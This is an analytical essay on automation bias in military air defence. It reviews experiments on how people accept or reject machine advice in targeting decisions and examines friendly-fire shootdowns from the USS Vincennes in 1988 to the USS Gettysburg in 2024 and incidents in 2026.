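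In a simulated decision to kill, untrained participants changed their answer more than half the time when a machine randomly disagreed with them. In other experiments, military cadets and medical specialists accepted wrong advice far less often, but they could check the evidence themselves and judged one case at a time.

### Acting on bad advice and trusting silence

Cummings and colleagues divide the mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. An officer makes the first kind by approving a shot at an airliner because the software rated it a threat, and the second by never looking at a slow aircraft full of explosives because the software rated it harmless.

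Cummings and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people made fewer errors with a reliable monitoring aid than with none. When the aid missed an event or recommended the wrong action, their errors rose significantly, even though they had reliable evidence that contradicted the aid.

Accurate advice encourages both kinds of error, just as an accurate dimming algorithm can discourage spot checks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

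Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid is wrong about 10 tracks in 100 and the operator accepts a fifth of its mistakes, leaving two wrong decisions. A better aid is wrong about only two tracks in 100, but the operator trusts it more and accepts four-fifths of its mistakes, leaving 1.6 wrong decisions on average. The better aid is still slightly safer, but the operator now catches one mistake in five instead of four in five, so human approval adds much less protection.

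Time pressure also discourages operators from checking the machine's advice, since they can skip the check and still give an answer. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, lists the usual ways people cope with a deadline: they work faster, concentrate on the information that seems most important, and ignore some of the rest.

### Simulated decisions about targets

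Some early evidence came from work on controlling Tomahawk cruise missiles. In 2004, Cummings found automation bias when an aid recommended a single course of action for redirecting missiles to targets that had just appeared. The frigate's proposal is also a single option, so the operator has nothing on the screen to compare it with.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger effects in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed half the time, whether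 or not the participant was right.

When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the laboratory reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and the 423 people online did so in 67.3%. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, where it was worse than chance. Almost everyone kept their answer when the robot agreed. The effect hardly depended on the robot being humanlike, since people also reversed 65.1% of the answers disputed by a machine that gave its verdict in a text box, much as a ship's console would.

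These participants could not check the advice, because the second image contained no clue to the right answer. They rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, and the online group thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Deferring to a better adviser would have been sensible, but they mistakenly assumed the robot was better when they had only just encountered it and it had told them it could be wrong. They could refuse its advice with a click but had very little information on which to base a refusal, so they met only part of the working test for human control.

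In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about AI changed about 20% of their answers, those with a moderate background changed 25%, and those with the most changed 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

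That curve shows how often advice changed people's minds, but not how often it misled them. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five on the practice questions, where guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing does not become less accurate by switching to another guess. People who got all five practice answers right changed their answers less often after AI advice (18%) than people who got none right (over 25%).

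Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

These figures understate the problem because they appear to include rounds in which the AI's advice was right. For cadets, they cover 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds with any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). For rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model puts the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Those rates still include rounds in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer, so there was nothing to change. If first answers were as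 accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), cadets gave up about 11% of the right answers that the AI disputed, and the public about 35%.

The cadets' advantage may come from their military education, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets volunteered and were better at the task to begin with. They also took part three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

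Working with an adviser for a long time does not seem to make people ignore its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months in a command-and-control simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a dilemma about how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. After receiving written advice to minimise total deaths, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their choice.

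The groups had 41 and 21 cadets, so the true difference between robot and human advisers could be as large as about 25 percentage points in either direction. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the result shows influence but not automation bias.

### Professionals and partial influence

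Some of the best recent evidence on working professionals comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing faulty advice. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

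Some of that 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice and no group repeated the task without the AI.

Advice can also influence people who don't adopt it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, (F − I) / (A − I), where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If an officer rates a contact's threat at 3 on a scale of 1 to 7, the software rates it at 6, and the officer settles on 4.5, the weight of advice is 1.5/3, or 0.5. In a separate analysis that also took a weighted average, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts nearly as much as their own initial estimate did.

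An officer who moves their own estimate halfway towards a machine's inaccurate threat score may feel independent and still fire at a contact they would otherwise have only watched. Experiments that offer only two answers detect this influence only if it is strong enough to reverse a decision.

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 in a laboratory, 423 online | No, they had only their memory | Reversed 58% and 67% of disputed answers |
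| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Sometimes; harder rounds could hide a feature | Changed 23% of answers after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | 236 cadets | Yes | Followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Yes | Replaced right estimates with wrong ones in about 7% of cases |

The low rates all come from trained people who could examine the evidence, which is encouraging for a crew with a good display and time to use it. However, none of these people had fourteen other cases waiting, and their evidence was a picture. An officer has to judge a missing IFF reply and a descent that could mean two different things, so the officer's situation may be somewhere between that of the cadets and that of Holbrook's participants.

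The survey of the public dates from 2022, before most people had used AI much. The researchers in these target-identification experiments decided when the advice would be wrong, so better AI would not have changed what participants saw. Better AI may have changed what people expect from a machine, but the cadets' results suggest that familiarity with AI does not necessarily make people more likely to trust bad advice.

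None of these experiments measured errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't, because participants could change an answer only if they had received advice. This is a serious gap for air defence, because the software may pass over many more tracks than it recommends shooting at.

### Mixed results on time pressure

Boussemart and colleagues gave 16 people, mostly students, five minutes to match missiles to targets, with an automated planner available on request. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. The reversal doubled the odds of using the planner (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance did not change significantly, perhaps because the planner made up for the lost time.

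The planner's output was always valid but usually not the best possible plan. The person who did best under pressure accepted its plan as good enough, then reassigned a pair of missiles. Others said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Asking for a plan takes some attention, but the frigate's recommendation appears without anyone asking, so accepting it may be easier for a busy officer than calling up a plan was for these participants.

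*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people relied more on automation under time pressure. A time limit did not lead the pathology experts to abandon more correct estimates after bad advice, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors when its advice was wrong, which a count of wrong decisions would not have shown.

Relying more on a machine can improve performance if the machine is better than the person. Rice and Keller found that people under time pressure followed an aid more closely, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no such benefit with a moderately reliable aid. People detected less under time pressure, and the authors warn that an aid of that quality can make skilled people perform worse than they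 would alone.

A navy therefore can't assume that a hurried officer will rely on the software only when doing so is justified. The navy would need to know how reliable the software is for the kind of attack the ship is facing.

### When people trust a machine too little

Trust calibration means matching one's trust in a machine to how reliable it is. Coxell, Shorter and colleagues (1995), in *Explanatory tool for decision support on data-fused panoramic cockpit displays*, studied the effects of trusting too little. Participants had to pick the most dangerous of three hostile aircraft, in scenarios developed with Royal Air Force crews. The display explained the situation, for example by showing where each enemy's missiles could reach, but did not recommend an action. Participants in a low-trust condition made fewer correct decisions and felt less aware of the situation than those in a high-trust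 condition. They did particularly badly when the explanations were in text alone.

Distrust also led some strike planners to refuse to use an unfamiliar algorithm that the researchers had described as imperfect, and these planners seemed to suffer most when the priorities changed. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey found that people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

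The frequency of undue distrust is harder to estimate. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. But this figure is very weak evidence about aversion, because it seems to include people who kept a correct answer after the AI had agreed with it. The cadets are reported to have rejected correct advice in 229 of 516 rounds, but only about half of the 516 would have contained correct advice. For that count to be right, the cadets would have to have started with a wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten of those rounds, which is implausible for people who scored 77% in practice.

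### What might help, and how long it takes

The quickest remedy is to tell people how far to trust the advice. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. Among the matched members of the public, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the descriptions gave the cadets no information about its accuracy.

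An operator can read a confidence label in a second, so it is practical when many threats arrive at once. Its value depends on whether it is accurate for the track in question. Software that has passed thousands of tests against fast missiles may display high confidence when it misjudges a slow aircraft. None of these experiments tested a label that varied with the difficulty of each case.

Explanations did badly as a check on the machine's advice in the British cockpit study. Participants remembered the hostile aircraft less well when shown explanations than when shown only the type, speed and direction of each threat. In a second experiment, they failed to identify incorrect text explanations. If people can't spot the errors in an explanation, it may make bad advice more persuasive. Reading an explanation also takes several seconds per track, which an officer with fifteen tracks can't spare.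 Liebhaber and Feher's cue-by-cue bars should be quicker to read, but researchers would have to test whether officers notice when a bar is wrong.

Another proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Rieger and Manzey tested this with people who searched X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. Time pressure made decisions worse, and the machine's advice reduced this effect only if it came after the person's own assessment.

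However, giving an independent answer first does not reliably prevent overtrust. Participants in Holbrook's experiments always answered first, yet switched to the AI's answer most of the time when it disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation, or showing the AI's advice only on request. They cite a meal-planning study in which similar measures reduced overtrust, but did not test these measures in decisions to kill. A first answer probably helps most when a person has evidence to base it on.

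This procedure also takes the most time. Horowitz and Kahn allowed seven to ten seconds for each aircraft. At that rate, fifteen first answers would take 105 to 150 seconds, but the officer has about a minute. A crew could reserve the procedure for contacts that might be airliners and accept the software's advice more readily on fast, low objects far from any air route. The crew would then depend on the software, or on a hurried person, to separate the two groups.

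Training on a system's failures takes no time during an engagement. People react more strongly to a failure than to a run of good advice, so seeing a system fail in training could make them check it more. They may also overreact, since Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that a failure increases distrust even of a usually very reliable system. No one assigned cadets at random to learn about an AI's failures, so their low error rate is at best indirect support for this kind of training. A good test would measure how often trained operators reject correct advice and how often they accept bad advice, then measure both again some months later.

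Another possible remedy, based on Tossell's experiment, is to present the opposing case. When the adviser later recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again, and about half of the 30 ended with their original choice. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing considerations together. Their cadets saw them one after the other, so the experiment shows only that people open to one piece of advice are open to its opposite. A display of both sides would also take time to read, as the navy's Basis for Assessment panel does.

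Adaptive automation changes how much of the work the machine does as conditions change. Cummings and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which it improved performance and situational awareness and reduced workload. The software can respond to events, such as the arrival of a raid, to a drop in the operator's performance, or to physical signs of strain. Each of these triggers has drawbacks. Designers must foresee the events, and people differ widely in how much work they can handle.

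The most ambitious option is to judge an operator's mental state from physical signs. One system that Cummings and colleagues describe combined 43 measurements and was right more than 85% of the time. At 85%, a system that reassessed an officer every ten seconds would get nearly two of its 12 assessments wrong during a two-minute attack. The software might then take over a task, or hand one back, while the officer was in the middle of a decision.

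Adaptive automation, such as a filter that comes on only when the screen is busy, can save time, but it is a poor cure for over-reliance because it is hardest to check when it is doing the most. Cummings and colleagues mention a simpler version that would switch the automation off for a set period every hour, so that operators have to work by hand. On a ship, this could be done in quiet periods so that operators would still have the automation during an attack.

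### Frameworks and models without operators

Recent proposals for human-machine teaming often combine several of these remedies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates live oversight from the slower work of looking for patterns across many decisions and correcting the system. This division suits air defence because an engineer reviewing a month of recommendations may find a fault that no officer could spot in a minute. However, the framework does not include a measurement of how many errors this arrangement would catch.

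*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) uses equations to simulate a human-AI team in which trust, shared awareness, the operator's mental load and the AI's authority change over time. Trust (T) and shared awareness (S) raise the AI's authority and uncertainty (σ) lowers it, at a combined rate of 0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ. The simulation starts with trust at 0.40, awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. The researchers chose these values for a hypothetical strike, and no operator took part.

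A model like this can help designers state their assumptions, but it can't predict how a crew will behave. In its published equation, mental load falls faster when people do more of the work by hand. The model also takes authority away from the AI when the operator is overloaded, which reduces the load according to the equation but would probably make matters worse for an officer with fifteen tracks on the screen.

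## Investigations of mistaken shootdowns

Unlike the experiments, accident investigations deal with real crews, whose equipment may be broken. This section covers three cases. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two jets from its own carrier group. Each time, people or software mistook a harmless aircraft for an attacker. Investigators mostly traced the mistakes to wrong or missing information about a particular track. Their published findings offer much less evidence that the crews had too many tracks to watch.

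### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American military's investigation, could check the crew's memories against data recorded by the ship's Aegis system.

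According to the tapes, the airliner was climbing steadily along a civil air corridor and its transponder was sending a civil code. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The mistake seems to have begun when an operator of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system reported a military code, probably because the operator had left the system's query window over the airport after the airliner departed, and a military aircraft on the ground replied. Another crew member then repeatedly called out that the contact was descending and speeding up, although Aegis data showed it climbing through about 12,000 feet at roughly 380 knots. Fogarty called the crew's misreading "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious effort to make the evidence fit what people already expected.

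The large screens in front of the captain showed the track's position but not its height, which appeared only as a number on a small panel at each console. A better display of height would have made the error easier to catch, and the navy later studied this problem in its research on displays.

A correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and thought it impossible to say how much the false report of a descent had affected the captain's decision. He pointed out that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within seconds. If the captain was already sure that the contact was an F-14, he would still have had several other reasons to fire even if he had known its correct altitude.

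The cruiser's captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to shoot, and spent part of that time directing the gun battle. There were other chances to stop the engagement. An officer said that the contact might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. The task force commander agreed by radio to the engagement if the cruiser gave a warning first, but knew only what the cruiser had reported. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same track to be no threat but did not challenge the cruiser.

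Fogarty found that stress and the speed of events contributed to the shootdown. Of the three cases, this one has the best evidence that a crew was overloaded. But much of the load came from the gunboats, the radio traffic and the ship's sharp turns, so hiding a few aircraft from the map would have reduced it only a little.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path resembled that of such a missile. The operators therefore saw a missile heading toward them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer.

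The British board of inquiry thought the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. It also found that the battery's main communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The operators had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed, but they had trained mainly on generic threats and very little on spotting false alarms.

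The crew could refuse to fire, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, but they lacked information, most of which was not in the shelter. The flight plan had never reached them, so rearranging the symbols on their screens could not have provided it. A short delay might, in effect, have made up for the missing flight plan, but waiting is hard for people who believe a missile is about to hit the vehicle beside them.

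On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to a 2018 book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, units had kept their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado so that the system could not fire by itself. When the false missile track appeared, an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready. In Scharre's account, the officer meant only to prepare for a shot, but the order removed the last safeguard against automatic fire. The battery was still in automatic mode, and it fired.

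The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and said that operators had been trained to trust the software. Such trust is closer to automation bias than anything in the Vincennes case, where the crew contradicted the system's correct record.

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that automation has left air defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They draw on both cases and on the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. They want international law to require that the operators of any such system understand how it works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and can scrutinise its targeting decisions. The Tornado's crew died partly because the first two conditions were not met. The third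 fits the Vincennes less well, because its crew needed to scrutinise one another.

### Three days back with the carrier

The shootdown by USS Gettysburg is a better test of modern equipment. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the ship as the first of its class to complete a deep modernisation and the most advanced of those still operating. It was also the air defence commander for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group, so its combat information center had the most responsibility for the group's air picture.

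The cruiser had little practice in that role with these ships and pilots. It had worked with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Before the deployment, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. One official on the group's staff told investigators that they never got the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

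The Gettysburg rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December 2024. Three days later the carrier group launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking shipping. The cruiser's crew had not helped plan the strikes, and members of its watch did not understand when they would happen, how the jets would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

The equipment was also unreliable, according to *The War Zone's How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the radio data network on which aircraft report their own position and identity, had been dropping out for weeks. IFF sometimes displayed old replies, sometimes left out replies from the military's encrypted mode, and sometimes failed to match a reply with the track that the ship's radar-sharing network had built. Such faults are harder to notice than a complete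 breakdown, because a system that works for most aircraft gives its users no reason to doubt a missing reply.

Marine Corps Times supplies most of the night's timings.

| 21 December 2024, GMT | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The group launches its strikes |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis retaliate sooner than expected, and commanders switch some strike jets to air defence |
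| 11.25 to 11.26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two returning jets |
| Until about 11.30 p.m. | The battle watch captain gives no order to stop firing |

The captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised to learn that strike jets were now flying air defence, and called a superior to object. So he was following events and willing to question them a few hours before the mistake.

### What the screen showed and what the crew believed

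At about the time the jets came back, a new watch took over in the combat information center. The new watch did not know that IFF was failing, as The Washington Times (2025) also reports. The crew had reduced the coverage of the cruiser's main air search radar because a helicopter was landing on the ship, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The group's airborne radar plane was also having trouble with its radar.

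The jets appeared on the screen as "unknown" contacts, and the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, which left few innocent explanations for a contact flying towards the carrier.

The reduced radar coverage may have made this worse. A contact that first appears at close range looks much like a sea-skimming missile that has just come over the horizon. The published findings don't establish that the jets appeared this way, but if they did, that would help explain how a trained crew could mistake an aircraft coming in to land for a missile.

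The first jet was a two-seat F/A-18 that had been refuelling others. Its crew saw the cruiser launch a missile and assumed its target was a drone they had been looking for. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. A second F/A-18 was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile coming. They lit the afterburners and nearly ejected, but then saw the missile's motor burn out. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

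Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports instead that the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact. The Washington Times also reports that the missile deactivated. If the ship did stop it, somebody on the cruiser must have recognised the error within seconds and been able to act on it. The aircrew's detailed account, in which the missile ran out of fuel and then hit the water, gives no sign of this but doesn't rule it out, since the pilots could not have seen what the cruiser was doing.

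### How long they had, and who could have stopped it

No published account gives the number of seconds between the first jet's appearance as an unknown contact and the order to fire. That is the most important missing figure for judging whether the captain had time to decide.

Investigators concluded that watchstanders, the people on duty across the strike group, had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They blamed a failure of "forceful backup", the navy's term for subordinates and colleagues speaking up firmly when they see a problem. But the group had all evening to notice that IFF was unreliable or to count the jets still in the air, so the finding does not mean that the captain had enough time in the last minute.

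At 11.25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed the symbols for friendly aircraft on what others had identified as a missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Other calls to cease fire went unheard or unheeded. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold fire.

The delay is less damning than it sounds, because both missiles had left the ship by 11.26. To prevent the second launch, an order had to arrive within about a minute. One given at 11.28 would have protected only the third aircraft and any others still on their way. Investigators nevertheless held that the admiral commanding the group should have stepped in to prevent the second shot. Before the first shot, only the cruiser's own crew were well placed to object, and they shared the captain's mistaken understanding of the situation.

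All the formal signs of control were present, since a person had to order each launch and the captain could have refused. The inquiry judged the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that the captain had "low situational awareness" and a team that was "unable to help him regain it". Under the working test, the captain was able to refuse, but his information was bad, and it is uncertain whether he had enough time.

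### Was it overload?

The crew may have had too much to watch, but the reported launch figures do not establish how many threats were on the screen at 11.25. Fortune (2024) reported a Houthi spokesman's claim to have launched eight drones and 17 cruise missiles, a total of 25 threats, well above the fifteen tracks on the hypothetical frigate. He had repeatedly made false claims about hitting an American carrier. Even if his total was accurate, the attack went on for hours, and the threats may not all have been on the screen at once.

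The record does show that the crew was distracted by a change of watch, a helicopter landing and a run of equipment faults, after an evening spent defending the group. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reports that fatigue may have contributed and that there was confusion over whether the attack had ended. If the crew thought it hadn't, they were expecting another missile. None of this shows that there were more tracks than the crew could follow. A watch that had just come on duty with wrong assumptions could make this mistake with only a few contacts on the screen.

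Over-reliance on technology has better support. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for trusting the ship's information too much and for not voicing concerns. The crew's over-reliance differed from that in the experiments on machine advice, where people followed a recommendation. The ship's system labelled the jets "unknown", and there is no published finding that it recommended a shot. The crew treated the absence of a friendly label as evidence of a missile, which is reasonable only when the equipment that supplies the label is working.

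U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists training, backup and cohesion in its short summary but doesn't mention the equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, though the same article describes the IFF malfunction. The phrase "mechanical failures" may refer to the missile and its launcher, which worked. The navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and a navy official said the IFF problem had turned up across the fleet, not just on cruisers.

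### More information, better information or less

The three cases differ in how far away the decisive fact was.

| Case | What would have contradicted the crew | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The aircraft was climbing | On a small panel in the same room |
| Patriot and the Tornado | A friendly aircraft was due back | Outside the battery, which had poor communications |
| Gettysburg | IFF was failing and jets were still in the air | Known to others on the ship or in the group |

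Each crew could already see the aircraft it shot at, so showing more tracks would not have prevented any of these shootdowns. A complete display guards against software hiding a real threat, but these crews mistook aircraft that were not threats for ones that were.

Showing fewer tracks would probably not have helped the Gettysburg's crew. Software that hid or dimmed friendly aircraft would have relied on the same faulty IFF, so the two unrecognised jets would have stood out even more.

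A log of changes might have helped more if it had recorded identification as well as movement. An entry showing that the contact had answered IFF as a friend half an hour earlier would have been hard to reconcile with the contact being a cruise missile. This would have worked only if the system had kept a single continuous track. If it lost the jet while the radar coverage was down and then started a new track, the entry would have been under the old track number, which nobody was looking at any more.

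The most valuable missing item was probably a fact about the equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer thinks there is a 10% chance that an approaching contact is a missile. A missile never answers IFF. If a working system fails to get an answer from one friendly jet in 50, silence raises the chance of a missile to about 85%:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.85

If the system is failing and gets no answer from half of the friendly jets, the same silence raises the chance to only 18%. An officer who knows about the fault should hold fire and check. But the screen looks the same in both cases, so the silence will seem like strong evidence to an officer who doesn't know.

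A warning about IFF would not have been enough on its own, because the crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. An officer who is 90% sure that a contact is a missile, and who knows that IFF misses half of all friendly aircraft, should be about 95% sure after getting no IFF reply. An officer who ignores IFF completely stays at 90%. Lowering that figure required correcting the crew's belief about the jets. The carrier launches and recovers jets one at a time, so a running count of those still airborne, shown on the cruiser's display or read out over the radio, would be cheap to provide and would take a second or two to understand.

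These arguments rely on the published sequence of events, and nobody has tested them. A busy crew could overlook a count as easily as any other number. Still, the arguments suggest that the Gettysburg's crew needed to know which of their own sources to doubt, and that the choice between complete and filtered displays, the subject of most of the research, was irrelevant in their case.

### Two incidents in 2026

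On the night of 1 March 2026, Washington time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that the jets were lost during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses".

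That wording may misleadingly suggest a missile battery with operators at consoles. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the episode who said that a Kuwaiti fighter was the likelier cause and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The EurAsian Times quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti pilot launched three missiles. If so, the case involves a pilot who could normally query the other aircraft's transponders and then fly close enough to look, which makes it weak evidence about operators watching screens in a control room. The early accounts don't explain why the usual checks failed.

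In the second incident, on 4 December 2026, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" in a preliminary assessment, but that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. An unnamed official told Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, that American forces had fired on it. Iranian drone and missile launches had preceded the incident, but there are no findings yet about what the other crew saw or how busy they were.

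The Pentagon announced two days later that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Anyone looking for such cases in official records will now have to search for both terms.

### What accident reports cannot settle

Investigators know the outcome, and this affects which facts they notice. The Gettysburg inquiry judged the shot against the "totality of information" available to the captain, and The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. Those points are easy to pick out for someone who knows the jets were friendly, but on the night they were mixed with stale IFF replies and whatever else made the contacts look like missiles. Woods and colleagues distinguish between data that is available and data whose meaning a person can work out in time. That distinction applies to the inquiry's standard as much as to the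 display.

A fairer test would be to give the same recordings to other crews, without telling them the outcome, and count how many fired. If nine crews in ten held fire, the captain's judgement would look poor. If half of them fired, many other crews would probably have made the same mistake, and replacing the captain would have solved very little.

Redaction makes such judgements harder for outsiders. The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four that the navy released together, and many of its conclusions are missing from the public version. The navy withheld the names of those it held responsible and any punishments. Accounts of the captain's departure conflict, with some outlets reporting that the navy relieved Hodges in January 2025 and The Washington Times describing the end of a standard two-year tour. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the navy had opened three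 reviews, including one by its safety centre to collect lessons. The public findings come from the command investigation, whose purpose includes deciding who was at fault, and this may have led investigators to focus more on people than on equipment.

Several factors combined in the Gettysburg shootdown, and removing almost any of them might have prevented it. Yet the ship had sailed for weeks with bad IFF and a bad data link without firing at a friendly aircraft. Watches change several times a day on every warship, and helicopters land constantly. The combination was unusual, and a navy can't determine from one accident how much each factor contributed or which repair would improve safety most. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, came close to making this point when he signed off on the report, admitting a failure to assess "the total risk accumulated" within the group.

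The largest gap in the evidence is how often crews made the correct decision. Marine Corps Times cites a chart in the investigation that shows more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks on navy forces since October 2023. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who then commanded the navy's surface forces, said in January 2025 that ships had fired about 120 missiles of the type the Gettysburg used. Two mistaken shots out of about 120 is about one in 60.

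This is a poor measure of how often crews misjudge friendly aircraft, because it counts shots and omits correct decisions not to shoot. Crews made such decisions every night about returning aircraft, airliners and helicopters, but nobody has published a count of them. The attack total is also not a count of engagements, since some missiles fell short and other forces dealt with some of the rest.

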